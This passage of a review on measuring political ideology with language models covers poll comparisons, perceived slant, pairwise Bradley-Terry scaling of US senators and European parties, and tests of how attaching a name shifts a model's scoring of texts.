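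This shows that tuning moved these models to the left, but it is weaker evidence that pretraining had put them where the median voter is. A model that answered with no regard to politics would also land near the centre, because its liberal and conservative answers would cancel out, and the untuned models did give a nearly even mix of the two. They weren't answering at random, since they gave the same answer more than 85% of the time when the researchers reversed the options. But a model can give a consistent mix of answers without sharing the public's views. Ceron and colleagues also found more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in the pretraining collections they examined, so pretraining and tuning may both contribute to the leftward lean.

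Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages. In a new conversation, the same model then judged how positively the writer of each description seemed to regard the person. The researchers avoided survey questions because they doubt that people normally talk to models that way.

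How favourable the models were to political figures varied with the language of the prompt and the region of the developer. American models prompted in English were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists than were Chinese models prompted in Chinese, which were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini was more favourable to figures associated with equality and the environment, and xAI's Grok to those associated with national sovereignty. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic resembled Grok more than Gemini.

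The effect of language fits the Zeitgeist claim, since Russian and English texts describe the same people differently. The differences between American models are harder to explain that way, because their developers draw on much the same English-language web. But the paper's title goes further than its evidence. Buyl and colleagues didn't ask the creators what they believe, and say they couldn't identify the causes because most companies disclose too little about how they build their models. Companies might filter their training text differently, hire different raters or write different instructions. Different filtering would change which published opinions a model learns from, and wouldn't require a political motive.

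Company policy affects whether a model answers at all. Before the 2024 election, Google restricted Gemini from answering election questions. Parikh and colleagues suspect that safety rules caused the refusals in their data. When Aldahoul and colleagues asked models to answer "as an LLM" rather than as a voter, several stopped taking positions.

More recent policies aim at even-handedness. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, makes an objective point of view the default. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Claude should be fair to people across the political spectrum and generally not volunteer opinions on hot-button issues. Anthropic has also released a test that pairs requests from opposite political sides and checks whether the model helps equally well with both. None of this requires the model's answers to match a poll. A model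 that followed such a policy perfectly would decline to say whether it supports a ban on abortion, and a pollster could learn nothing about public opinion from that refusal.

### Slant and error

For *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked 10,007 Americans to judge models' answers to political questions, collecting 180,126 assessments. People saw nearly all the models as leaning left, and many Democrats agreed with Republicans about this. When the researchers prompted the models to be neutral, people saw less slant. This suggests that the lean depends partly on how a model presents an answer, which developers can adjust.

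But an answer that looks slanted can still be correct. A model that correctly replied in 2024 that crime had fallen would have looked biased to many Republicans, because 90% of Republicans thought it had risen. An answer that gave both views equal weight would probably have seemed fairer but been less accurate. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall measured people's perceptions, which matter to a company that wants the public to trust its product, but their data can't show how often the models were wrong.

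Aldahoul and colleagues make a related point about the word "bias". In statistics it means the difference between an estimate and the true value, so it requires a true value. Voters' support for a carbon tax has one, as did their opinion of Harris, so we can call a prediction of 80% an error. Whether a carbon tax is a good idea has no agreed true value. A model that favours the tax differs from the median voter, but this is an error only if someone was using its answer to estimate the median voter's view.

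This reply has a limit, because a model that leans towards Democrats' views may also overestimate how many people share them. That would fit the predictions for Harris. Parikh and colleagues mention the resemblance but warn against reading it as the models' own preference. A test would ask the same model, before and after instruction tuning, for its own position on an issue and its estimate of public support. If tuning changed the model's positions but not its estimates, the slant would be a nuisance to users but not a major problem for pollsters.

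### Which kind of public belief the polls rule out

The polls are strong evidence that a model's answers are not a sample of public opinion. If they were, they would include disagreement, the subgroups would add up to the whole, and all 43 models would not fall on the same side of the political centre. These discrepancies appear in models from several companies, and the Verasight results suggest that they persist in newer models.

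A model may still have learned a good deal about public opinion second-hand. Trump's approval rating is the subject of many articles, so a model can learn it like any other widely reported fact. That would explain why models do best on the questions where a new poll is least needed. It also means that a good match on a famous question is weak evidence of how well the same model will do on a question nobody has asked before.

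The remaining interpretation is that models reproduce published opinion, which post-training then adjusts. Poll data alone can't confirm this. If news coverage of Harris was much more favorable than the public's view of her, the predictions of 60% or more would fit this interpretation well, but none of these researchers measured the coverage.

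## Using models to place politicians and parties on a scale

Political scientists have several scales of US senators, some built from votes and others from people's judgments. If a language model mainly reproduces published opinion, a scale built from its answers should resemble the judgment-based scales more than the vote-based ones. It does, though the difference is less clear than it appears from some published figures.

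### How comparisons become a scale

Wu and colleagues had ChatGPT, which then used GPT-3.5, compare every pair of 102 senators. They ran the 5,151 pairs three times, for a total of 15,453 comparisons. In each prompt, they gave both senators' names, parties and states and asked who was more liberal. If both were Republicans, they asked who was more conservative instead, because ChatGPT often replied that neither was more liberal. Asking for one ranked list would have been simpler, but when asked for one, ChatGPT sometimes left senators out, gave inconsistent orders or refused.

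ChatGPT usually replied with a short explanation, so Wu and colleagues used a second prompt to extract the winner's name, and counted a tie as half a win for each senator. In one explanation, ChatGPT wrote that Ed Markey "has generally been considered more liberal" than his fellow Democrat Cory Booker, who "is often seen as a moderate". These phrases describe reputations, although the question mentioned only records and statements. They are only weak evidence that the answer drew on reputation, because a model may write an explanation to fit a choice it has already made.

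The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model for contests between pairs, turns the wins into scores. As *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) sets it out, each item i has a positive strength αᵢ, and the probability that i beats j is

Pr(i beats j) = αᵢ / (αᵢ + αⱼ)

If λ is the natural logarithm of α, this becomes

ln [Pr(i beats j) / Pr(j beats i)] = λᵢ − λⱼ

A senator's λ is his or her position on the scale. Suppose ChatGPT names senator A as more conservative than B 75% of the time. The odds are 3 to 1, so A is ln 3, or about 1.10, to the right of B. If ChatGPT also names B as more conservative than C 75% of the time, A is about 2.20 to the right of C. That implies odds of 9 to 1, so ChatGPT should name A as more conservative than C 90% of the time. Real answers aren't this consistent, so the software calculates the scores that best fit all 15,453 of them. Wu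 and colleagues then rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1.

The gaps on this scale depend on how often ChatGPT names one senator over another, which isn't the same as how much the two disagree about policy. If ChatGPT always named senator A over senator B because of a trivial difference, its answers about that pair alone would imply an infinite gap. Inconsistent answers about other pairs and a statistical correction keep the estimates finite. The order of the senators is therefore easier to defend than the distances between them.

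The Bradley-Terry model also assumes that the comparisons are independent. Each senator appears in 303 of them. If ChatGPT bases all 303 answers on one general impression of the senator, a mistake in that impression will affect them all.

### What the senators' scores match

DW-NOMINATE assigns positions to senators and to the two sides of each roll-call vote so that senators mostly vote for the side nearer to them. Researchers usually read its first dimension as running from liberal to conservative. To measure perceived ideology, the political scientists Daniel Hopkins and Hans Noel had 1,110 activists compare pairs of senators in April 2021, then used the Bradley-Terry model to turn their answers into a scale. Adam Bonica's scale uses campaign donations.

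The correlation between ChatGPT's scores and DW-NOMINATE, which is based on roll-call votes, is 0.967. Much of that comes from party, because DW-NOMINATE puts every Democrat to the left of every Republican and the prompt stated each senator's party. Party alone could therefore have produced a high correlation. Within the parties, the correlation is 0.838 for Democrats and 0.649 for Republicans. The square of 0.649 is 0.42, so votes account for less than half of the variation in ChatGPT's scores for Republicans.

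The three existing scales also agree closely with one another, which makes it hard to tell which of them ChatGPT's scores follow. Wu and colleagues therefore calculated partial correlations. For votes, they took ChatGPT's scores and DW-NOMINATE, removed from each whatever the activists' ratings and the donations could predict, and correlated what remained.

| Correlation with ChatGPT's scores | Votes | Activists' perceptions | Donations |
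|---|---|---|---|
| All senators, ordinary | 0.967 | 0.941 | 0.933 |
| All senators, partial | 0.441 | 0.621 | 0.300 |
| Democrats, partial | 0.578 | 0.592 | 0.334 |
| Republicans, partial | 0.467 | 0.678 | −0.360 |

Votes have the highest ordinary correlation with ChatGPT's scores, but activists' perceptions have the highest partial correlation, even though the prompt asked about voting records. Squaring the partial correlations shows that perceptions explain about 39% of the variation in ChatGPT's scores left unexplained by votes and donations, while votes explain about 19% of the variation left unexplained by perceptions and donations. A second test also supports this pattern. Wu and colleagues predicted the activists' ratings from both ChatGPT's scores and DW-NOMINATE, and found that dropping ChatGPT's scores made the prediction clearly worse, while dropping DW-NOMINATE made no detectable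 difference.

These results are good evidence that ChatGPT's scores aren't a copy of any one scale, but weaker evidence that perception matters more than votes. Only about 90 senators have all the scores, so the 95% intervals overlap, at roughly 0.47 to 0.74 for perceptions and 0.25 to 0.60 for votes. Among Democrats, the two estimates are nearly equal. The activists also compared senators in pairs, as ChatGPT did, and the same statistical model produced both scales, which may have made the scales more alike.

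Partial correlations also depend on how well each scale measures what it is supposed to. If DW-NOMINATE summarises a senator's votes badly, a model with a complete record of those votes could still score the senator differently. Partial correlations don't reveal causes either. Activists follow votes too, so a model that based its scores on the voting record, weighted much as activists weight it, would produce the same pattern even if its training data contained no one's opinions. The negative figure for Republican donations is another reason for caution. Among Republicans with similar votes and reputations, those with more conservative donors got less conservative scores. That is hard to explain, and with fewer than 50 Republicans it could be a fluke.

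### When votes and reputation disagree

Bernie Sanders is the clearest case in which reputation seems closer to ideology than voting records are. Suppose he votes against a Democratic health bill because he thinks it is too timid, while Republicans vote against it because they think it is too expensive. A single left-right scale can explain his vote only by moving him towards the Republicans. DW-NOMINATE, which places senators by their votes, therefore ranks Elizabeth Warren and Kamala Harris as the most liberal, while Sanders and Warren are the most liberal on ChatGPT's scale and in the activists' view.

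The votes may still contain part of what the first dimension misses. DW-NOMINATE has a second dimension, which some researchers interpret as separating the political establishment from its opponents. ChatGPT's scores correlate with it at 0.583 among Democrats but only 0.027 among Republicans. Using both dimensions might therefore bring the vote-based scale closer to ChatGPT's for Democrats, but probably not for Republicans.

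ChatGPT's scale also places Joe Manchin, then a Democratic senator from West Virginia, to the right of Susan Collins, a Republican from Maine. Wu and colleagues find this sensible because Manchin opposes abortion and Collins supports abortion rights. But abortion is only one issue, and the order may depend on how researchers ask the model.

O'Hagan and Schein (2024), in *Measurement in the Age of LLMs*, gave GPT-3.5 a list of the senators who served from 2015 to 2017 and asked it to score each one, with negative numbers for the left and positive numbers for the right. They repeated this with the list in many random orders and averaged the results. Manchin and Collins scored closest to zero, but each was on their own party's side. The difference from the other study could also come from the period, since the two studies covered different Congresses. O'Hagan and Schein had begun the project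 to convince a colleague that asking a model for scores was a terrible idea, but their scores correlated with DW-NOMINATE at 0.97 overall, and at 0.83 and 0.72 within the two parties.

Nine of the ten senators whose ranks differ most between ChatGPT's scale and DW-NOMINATE are Republicans. Besides McConnell, they include Chuck Grassley, who is 48th most conservative by votes and 8th according to ChatGPT, and Lindsey Graham, who moves from 45th to 11th. Wu and colleagues suggest that stances towards Trump may explain such gaps, and give Grassley's vocal support for Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the Supreme Court as an example. Roll calls don't record how vocal a senator was, and nearly every Republican voted for Kavanaugh. But the Senate confirmed him in 2018, before the Congress they studied, so if the nomination does explain Grassley's score, part of that score comes from an earlier period.

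Neither votes nor reputation is always a better measure of ideology, because the two can differ for different reasons. Sanders's reputation reflects motives that his votes don't show. For Grassley and McConnell, reputation may have more to do with loyalty to a president than with policy. If a senator defended the president on television every week but voted for larger budgets than most of his party, ChatGPT's scale would probably make him look very conservative and DW-NOMINATE would make him look moderate. A researcher studying budgets should prefer the votes, while one studying why he wins primaries may learn more from his reputation.

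### Gun control and a vote after the cutoff

The method is most useful where no scale exists. Wu and colleagues asked ChatGPT which senator in each of the same 5,151 pairs was more likely to support gun control. Sanders, the most liberal senator on the general scale, ranked in the middle of the Democrats. This fits his caution on the issue as a senator from Vermont, where many people hunt. Mark Kelly, a centrist Democrat on the general scale, ranked among the strongest supporters. He became an advocate of gun control after a gunman tried to kill his wife, Gabby Giffords, then a member of Congress. Pat Toomey, who had broken with his party to support background checks, ranked as the most supportive Republican.

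The National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, grades politicians on gun policy. Among Republicans, DW-NOMINATE explains almost none of the variation in the NRA's grades, and ChatGPT's gun-control scores explain about 21% of it. But the grades were public, so ChatGPT's training text may have included them.

ChatGPT's gun-control scores can't reflect votes on the Bipartisan Safer Communities Act, a gun-safety law of June 2022, because its training text ended in September 2021. All the Senate Democrats and 15 Republicans voted for the act. Wu and colleagues predicted the votes of 45 Republicans from their gun-control and DW-NOMINATE scores. Among Republicans with the same DW-NOMINATE score, one who was a tenth of the scale more supportive of gun control had about 8.6 times the odds of voting yes. The estimate is very imprecise because there were so few senators, with a 95% interval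 from about 1.7 to 43. DW-NOMINATE made no statistically significant difference once the gun-control scores were in the model.

This is the study's best evidence that the scores do more than reproduce older scales, though a senator's reputation can also predict a vote. Anyone who had read that Toomey supported background checks could have guessed that he was more likely than most Republicans to support the law. The result therefore shows that ChatGPT had learned something informative about senators and guns, whether from their votes or from what journalists wrote about them.

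Wu and colleagues built a similar scale for abortion from ChatGPT's answers. NARAL, an abortion-rights group, grades senators on their votes, and the scale predicted those grades better than DW-NOMINATE, which is built from votes on every issue. However, the grades dated from 2020, so they may have been in ChatGPT's training data.

### European parties

Votes are less useful for comparing parties across countries, since a Danish and a Greek party never vote on the same bills in their national parliaments. In *Mapping (A)Ideology*, Di Leo, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used the pairwise method to place European parties at the time of each European Parliament election from 1979 to 2019. They gave GPT-3.5 the names and countries of two parties and asked which was more right-wing in that year. They repeated the question seven times for each pair, kept the most common answer and applied a Bradley-Terry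 model to the results.

They compared the results with three other measures. In the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, political scientists place parties from left to right. The True European Voter dataset combines national surveys in which voters do the same. For the Manifesto Project, coders sort the statements in each party's election manifesto into policy categories, and a formula turns the totals into a left-right score. With all years combined, GPT-3.5's scores had a correlation of 0.77 with the experts' placements, 0.68 with the voters' placements and 0.49 with the manifesto scores.

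Di Leo and colleagues conclude that GPT-3.5's scores reflect the "reputational, rather than policy-based, aspect of party positioning". A manifesto sets out what a party says it will do, whereas experts and voters report how they see the party. In a regression that included both experts and manifestos, the coefficient for experts was about seven times as large as the one for manifestos. This fits the idea that models return published opinion, and it fits the senators' results, where perceptions had the highest partial correlation.

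Some results in the *Online Appendix for Mapping (A)Ideology* show that the manifesto scores are a poor benchmark. On a scale from −100 (extreme left) to 100 (extreme right), the standard formula gave the Communist Party of Greece a score of 70.59 for 2009, which Di Leo and colleagues suspect comes from a typing error. GPT-3.5 had put the party on the left. Removing that party and one other Greek party raised the correlation with manifestos in southern Europe from −0.11 to 0.55. The experts matched the manifestos no better than GPT-3.5 did for 2009, with a correlation of 0.44 for each.

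The correlation with manifestos also depends on the formula used to score them. Di Leo and colleagues scored the 2009 manifestos in four ways. The standard formula gave a correlation of 0.45 with GPT-3.5's scores. A formula that allows for issues on which all parties take the same side gave 0.687, which is closer to the 0.78 for experts and above the 0.58 for voters. A third gave a correlation of about zero, so it would be unfair to pick the formula that fits best. But the "reputational" reading rests largely on a low correlation with manifestos, which is partly due to how researchers score them.

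The wording of the prompt may also have moved the answers towards the experts' placements, because Di Leo and colleagues took the phrase "overall ideological stance" from the expert survey. A prompt that asked what each party had promised in its manifesto might have produced answers closer to the manifestos.

GPT-3.5 did much worse at measuring change over time. When Di Leo and colleagues compared how far parties had moved between one European election and the next, the correlations between changes in GPT-3.5's placements and changes in the other measures were mostly indistinguishable from zero. A model that repeated parties' long-standing reputations would produce this result. But the measures based on experts, voters and manifestos also mostly differed on which parties had moved, so there was no reliable benchmark. The high correlations in any single year therefore show that GPT-3.5 could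 place parties roughly correctly, but not whether its answers would change when a party changed its policies.

A test on later elections does not settle this either. For elections after the end of GPT-3.5's training text, its scores correlated with the manifestos at about 0.5, close to the figure for earlier years. Most parties change little between elections, so a model could do this well by repeating their earlier positions.

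### Newer models and lesser-known politicians

If a larger or newer model has learned more about what parties actually propose, as it might have, its scores should move closer to the manifestos as well as to the experts. Di Leo and colleagues also ran the comparisons with GPT-4o, and the figures below are averages of their yearly correlations.

| Model | Experts | Voters | Manifestos |
|---|---|---|---|
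| GPT-3.5 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.56 |

GPT-4o came much closer than the weaker model to how experts and voters see the parties, but only slightly closer to the manifestos. We would expect this if GPT-4o had mainly learned the parties' reputations more accurately. Errors in the manifesto scores could also explain it, because they limit how strongly anything can correlate with those scores.

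Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026), in *JEV versus LLMs*, reran all 347,801 party comparisons with models available in autumn 2026. The average correlation with the experts was 0.844 for GPT-6 Luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, 0.755 for the open-weight Qwen3.8-27B, and 0.877 for JEV, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers rather than text. Luna and JEV were well above GPT-3.5 but below GPT-4o, and Qwen was slightly below GPT-3.5. The comparison isn't exact, because Denney and DiGiuseppe asked about each pair only once. Still, newer models evidently don't always match the experts better, so a researcher who switches models needs to check the scale again.

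In *Knowing Which, Not How Much* (Attia and Chudziak, 2026), seven models were much worse at placing parties on a scale than at comparing them. The study covered four large parties in Japan and four in South Korea, and asked how much emphasis each put on issues such as military spending or the environment, not where each stood between left and right. When models had to name which of the four parties emphasised an issue most, they were right 58.1% of the time, compared with 22.2% for the best fixed guess. When they had to say whether one party gave an issue major, moderate, minor or no emphasis, they were right 22.4% of the time, less than the 37.9% they would have scored by always answering "not a stated priority".

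Attia and Chudziak's explanation is that people often write that one party cares more about welfare than its rivals, but seldom write what share of its manifesto concerns welfare. Putting the correct levels in the prompt raised accuracy on the second task to 95.6%, so the models could use the scale but lacked the facts. This supports using pairwise comparisons, but it is also another reason to distrust the distances that the Bradley-Terry model produces, since a language model can rank parties correctly without accurate information about how far apart they are.

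Attia and Chudziak left out minor parties because a pilot had shown that models had little information about them. The same problem probably affects little-known politicians, though the evidence is indirect. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how similar models' outputs were for different politicians. The most similar outputs tended to be for politicians who shared a first name, such as Piotr or Brian, and were often more alike than those for politicians from the same party. Names and nationality mattered most for people who were mentioned less often in the text. The study audited bias and didn't build an ideological scale, but it suggests that models may rely on names and nationality when they have little other information. A first-term state legislator may have hardly any of the reputation that a model can report for Mitch McConnell,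 but the model can still name a winner in every pair.

### Consistent answers

A formula makes it clear why the correlation of at least 0.997 between runs of the senator study is evidence of reliability only. Suppose that each score is the sum of the position the researcher wants (t), an error that is the same in every run (b), and random noise (e). The correlation between two runs is then

r = Var(t + b) / [Var(t + b) + Var(e)]

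where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. A correlation of 0.997 means that noise makes up about 0.3% of the variance. It doesn't reveal how the other 99.7% divides between the position and the stable error.

Di Leo and colleagues tried other models on European parties. In an extreme case, Falcon 7B, a small open model, always answered "Party 1". Its answers would have agreed perfectly if the test had been repeated, but they contained no information about the parties.

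Changing the prompt reveals more about a scale's reliability than repeating it. Three runs of GPT-3.5 on the 2009 parties correlated at about 0.999 with one another. But when Di Leo and colleagues asked which party was more left-wing, instead of more right-wing, the new scales correlated with the originals at only 0.78 to 0.92. Adding four correct examples to the prompt changed the results even more, lowering the 2009 correlation with experts from 0.78 to 0.44. GPT-3.5's probabilities did not reflect this instability, averaging 99.97% for the answers it gave. Denney and DiGiuseppe report that a newer model, GPT-6 Luna, also gave extreme probabilities, below 0.01 or above 0.99, for 74% of the party comparisons.

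Comparing several models can expose mistakes that only one of them makes. In *The Model as One Rater Among Several*, Gara (2026) had nine models from eight laboratories place 80 parties from the Middle East and North Africa, where expert surveys and manifesto data are scarce. The models agreed closely, scoring 0.86 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Gara warns that this agreement also shows only reliability, because models trained on overlapping text can share an error that comparing them would not reveal. He thinks the models may share the view of the Middle East found in English-language media.

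The models disagreed most sharply over whether certain parties supported or opposed the foundations of the state. When a party has overthrown one regime and now defends another, the answer depends on which regime the question refers to. About two thirds of the widest disagreements came from different readings of the question like this, and a more accurate model wouldn't remove them.

### Why models agree with experts

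A model could match an expert scale because its training text contained the scale, because it learned from the same sources as the experts, or because it combined scattered facts into a judgment that nobody had written down. If it memorised the scale, its answers add nothing to the original. If it learned from the same sources, it may make the same mistakes as the experts. Only a model that can combine facts would be much use for traits that nobody has measured.

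ChatGPT's training text must have included something about DW-NOMINATE, because ChatGPT could describe it when Wu and colleagues asked. But ChatGPT's own scale of senators is not a copy. DW-NOMINATE ranks Mike Lee and Rand Paul as the most conservative senators, while ChatGPT's scale puts Tom Cotton and Mitch McConnell there. A senator's rank differs between the two scales by 8.3 places on average. ChatGPT could not have copied a gun-control scale either, because none existed.

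Di Leo and colleagues searched 103 releases of the web archive Common Crawl for data files from the European party benchmarks. They found mostly codebooks and other documentation, which makes it less likely that the models copied the expert placements wholesale. But the search left out ordinary web pages, and a model trained on an encyclopaedia entry calling a party "centre-right" may have learned the experts' verdict without seeing their data. Denney and DiGiuseppe also point out that the expert placements were public before developers trained the current models, so some of the agreement may come from recall.

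GPT-3.5's mistakes are further evidence that it didn't simply copy experts' scores. Experts placed the Swedish People's Party of Finland at 6.80 on a scale from 0 (left) to 10 (right), and Bulgaria's Movement for Rights and Freedoms at 4.27. GPT-3.5 put both well to the left. The first party represents Finland's Swedish speakers and the second draws much of its support from Bulgaria's Turkish minority, so GPT-3.5 may have associated minority parties with the left.

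Shared sources explain more of the evidence. Political scientists who rate parties read newspapers and follow campaigns, and much of what they read is also in the models' training text. We would then expect models to match experts and voters better than they match manifestos. Di Leo and colleagues found this pattern, and they suspect that GPT-3.5 and the experts have similar biases. If so, their agreement doesn't independently confirm that either is right.

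The gun-control scale is the best evidence that a model can combine information. Hardly anyone can have compared most of the 5,151 pairs of senators in print, so ChatGPT must at least have combined separate descriptions of two senators. That may be easy. O'Hagan and Schein observe that many documents link politicians' names directly to their beliefs, and that people can call Sanders a socialist without knowing much about politics. If ChatGPT combined the senators' reputations, the scale still reflects those reputations, even if nobody had published the comparisons.

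A better test would use legislators whose votes contradict their press coverage, since the model's scores should follow the votes only if it had learned from the voting record. Obscure legislators would also help, because few people have written about them. *Graph-Augmented LLMs for Swiss MP Ideology Prediction* (2026) uses vote-based scores for 225 members of the Swiss National Council who served between 2015 and 2019, most of them little known outside Switzerland. A researcher could give a model only their names, parties and cantons, without retrieval, and check whether it could order members of the same party. If it did little better than guessing, its success with American senators would probably come more from what people have written about them than from their votes.

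## Reading a supplied text versus recalling a reputation

When a researcher asks a model where Mitch McConnell stands politically, the answer depends on what the training text contained about him. The researcher can instead give the model one of his speeches and ask it to score the speech's political position. This should also work for a first-term state legislator whom hardly anyone has written about. If the model used only the supplied words, the speaker's reputation would not affect the score. Experiments suggest that models do use the words, but that attaching a name can change the score a good deal.

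### Asking and averaging

In *Positioning Political Texts with Large Language Models by Asking and Averaging*, Le Mens and Gallego (2023) asked models to place short texts on a scale from 0 (extremely left) to 100 (extremely right). They placed long documents by averaging the scores of their sentences, and senators by averaging the scores of their tweets.

One test used 899 tweets by members of Congress. About 20 Americans rated each tweet after seeing only its text. The models also received the text without the author's name, but with a note that a member of Congress had published it. The correlation between the model's ratings and the average human rating was 0.90 for GPT-4, 0.92 for GPT-4o and 0.94 for GPT-4 Turbo. The politicians posted the tweets after GPT-4's training text ended, so GPT-4 can't have memorised them.

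Much of this agreement comes from telling the parties apart. Within each party, GPT-4o's correlation was 0.68 for Democrats' tweets and 0.66 for Republicans'. These correlations exclude 342 tweets that GPT-4o did not score, most of which many of the human raters had also found unpolitical. But people also disagree about individual tweets, and GPT-4o's score predicted one person's rating about as well as the average rating of seven other people did.

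The best models' correlations also exceeded 0.90 on longer material. Le Mens and Gallego averaged the scores of 100 tweets from each of 98 senators and compared these averages with positions estimated from roll-call votes. They also scored 18 British party manifestos, which experts had coded sentence by sentence, and 36 speeches in ten languages from a European Parliament debate on coal subsidies.

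Agreement with the tweet ratings is better evidence that the models read the text than agreement with an expert survey would be, because the raters had only the text to judge. However, neither the raters nor the models received a definition of "left" or "right", so the scores depend on how people ordinarily use those terms.

### Manifestos and coalition agreements

Benoit, De Marchi and colleagues (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Analyze Political Texts Through Natural Language Understanding*, added a summary step between the text and the score. They collected 235 party manifestos in 21 languages. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each wrote a short English summary of each manifesto's position on each of six issues. Each model then scored all three summaries from 1 to 7, or answered "NA" if a summary contained no position. The researchers ran the scoring twice, once with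 example summaries in the prompt and once without, and averaged the 18 scores for each issue in a manifesto.

The table compares these averages with expert surveys of the same parties. It also shows how well two random halves of an expert panel agreed. The last two columns show how often a coalition government's agreed policy fell between the positions of its member parties.

| Issue | Correlation, models and experts | Correlation, two halves of an expert panel | Coalition policy in range, models | Coalition policy in range, hand coding |
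|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes and public services | 0.87 | 0.88 | 76% | 36% |
| Social lifestyle | 0.92 | 0.91 | 75% | 45% |
| Immigration | 0.89 | 0.88 | 53% | 14% |
| European Union | 0.91 | 0.95 | 57% | 45% |
| Environment | 0.82 | 0.84 | 78% | 18% |
| Decentralisation | 0.49 | 0.78 | 43% | 61% |

On every issue except decentralisation, the models agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another. In a 2026 summary for the American Journal of Political Science, Benoit and colleagues say that models can locate positions better than experts, but the test can't show that because it uses experts as the benchmark.

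A model could agree fairly well with experts by ignoring the manifesto and recalling the party's reputation, so high agreement doesn't show that the models relied on the manifestos. Experts answer from everything they know about a party, and when Di Leo and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 only parties' names and countries, its left-right placements agreed fairly closely with the experts'.

Decentralisation is more informative, because parties' reputations on it differ from their texts. Experts spread the parties across the whole scale, but nearly all the manifestos favour giving power to regions. The models' scores followed the manifestos. Benoit and colleagues argue that models reproducing memorised expert scores would have matched the experts on this issue as well. This is a good argument, though the models may have learned less about parties' reputations on regional government than on immigration.

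The coalition test uses a prediction shared by most theories of coalition government, that a coalition's policy will fall within the range of its members' positions. If it fell outside, every member would gain from moving it back inside. Across 23 coalition agreements and six issues, the models' scores met this condition 64% of the time, compared with 38% for scores hand-coded by the Manifesto Project's method. This favours the models as instruments, but it doesn't separate reading from recall either. A model that identified the parties and placed their coalition somewhere between them would also meet this condition.

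### The same words under different names

Researchers measure the effect of reputation directly by keeping the words fixed and changing the name attached to them. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, did this with 200 statements on immigration from Austrian election manifestos, such as "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy". Four models from OpenAI and Meta judged whether each statement was positive, negative or neutral about immigration, both without a party label and with each of four party labels.

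The left-wing Greens' label made a "positive" answer 13.9 percentage points more likely, while the far-right Freedom Party's label made a "negative" answer 17.2 points more likely. The centre-left Social Democrats' label made a "positive" answer 6.7 points more likely.

Vallejo Vera and Driggers repeated an experiment previously run on ten human coders, whose answers changed only in response to the Green and Freedom Party labels. The models also reacted to the labels of the two centrist parties. The figures above are the cautious estimates. In the statistical specification that best matches the human study, the Green label raised "positive" answers by about 46 points for the models and 22 for the people.

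A party's name can help a model interpret a vague text. A promise of "objective" immigration policy reveals very little by itself, but a reader who knows that it comes from the Freedom Party can reasonably guess that the party wants fewer immigrants. Vallejo Vera and Driggers accept that such cues can improve a model's labels if what the model has learned about the party is correct. A researcher studying what a party intends may therefore want to keep the name. But the name will pull the score of a new manifesto towards the party's old reputation, so a researcher studying whether a party has changed its position should remove it.

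An author's reputation may affect a model's reading of a text most when the text contradicts that reputation. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models rate their agreement with 4,800 statements under ten descriptions of the source. On international politics, the Chinese model DeepSeek Reasoner agreed about 24 points less when the prompt attributed a statement to "a person from China" than when it named no source. The drop for OpenAI's o3-mini was under 3 points. In one case, DeepSeek Reasoner gave a statement supporting Taiwan's independence 85% agreement when the prompt attributed it to "a person" and 0% when the prompt attributed it to "a person from China". Its written reasoning was that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle.

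*Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) interprets such cases as sensitivity to whether a position fits the speaker's identity. If models show the same sensitivity when they place texts on a scale, a senator's speech breaking with his party would be unusually hard to score with his name attached. This still needs testing, because Germani and Spitale measured agreement rather than placement on a scale.

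A name can also lead a model to rely on an out-of-date reputation. In *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?*, Yeste, Greco and colleagues (2026) collected 1,075 posts on X by the leaders of Spain's three main parties and removed the leaders' and parties' names. An open-weight OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, then judged every post in the role of various people. It saw each post once anonymously and once under each leader's name, regardless of who wrote it. On a scale from −1 (reject) to 1 (support), adding the name of Pedro Sánchez, the Socialist prime minister, or Alberto Núñez Feijóo, the conservative opposition leader, lowered average support by 0.10. Adding the name of Santiago Abascal, who leads the radical-right party Vox, lowered it by 0.19. About two thirds of the answers did not change.

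Among the right-wing personas, Feijóo's name did the least damage, then Abascal's, then Sánchez's. Right-wing respondents ranked the leaders in the same order in every monthly Spanish survey from April 2022 to December 2024, but in only 4 of the 20 surveys since then, as Abascal caught up with Feijóo. The model's knowledge cutoff is June 2024. The timing is consistent with the cutoff explaining why the model's order differs from most of the recent surveys, though Yeste and colleagues can't prove that it does.

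### The name-masking test

A researcher can run a similar experiment on her own texts before trusting the scores:

1. Replace the names of the author and party, and other identifying details such as slogans and account names, with neutral placeholders.
2. Have the model score each text with no name, with the true author's name and with a rival's name, keeping the rest of the prompt the same.
3. Compare how far the score moves when only the name changes with how far it moves when only the text changes.

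Here is an example with invented numbers, for two manifestos on a scale from 0 (left) to 100 (right).

| | No name | Left party's name | Right party's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left party's manifesto | 40 | 33 | 48 |
| Right party's manifesto | 60 | 52 | 67 |

With the correct names, the parties score 67 and 33, a gap of 34 points. Changing the name on either manifesto moves its score by 15 points, and changing the manifesto under either name moves the score by 19. Reputation therefore accounts for 15/34, or about 44%, of the gap, and the text accounts for the rest. With no names, the gap is 20 points, close to the 19 that the text contributes.

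Real scores won't add up this neatly. A swapped name can produce nonsense, such as an opposition leader speaking for the government. In the Spanish study, a simple keyword rule flagged 46% of the posts as implausible under at least one of the three names, and the names lowered support most in those posts. Any name may also have some effect, whatever its reputation. A version with an invented party would show how large that effect is.

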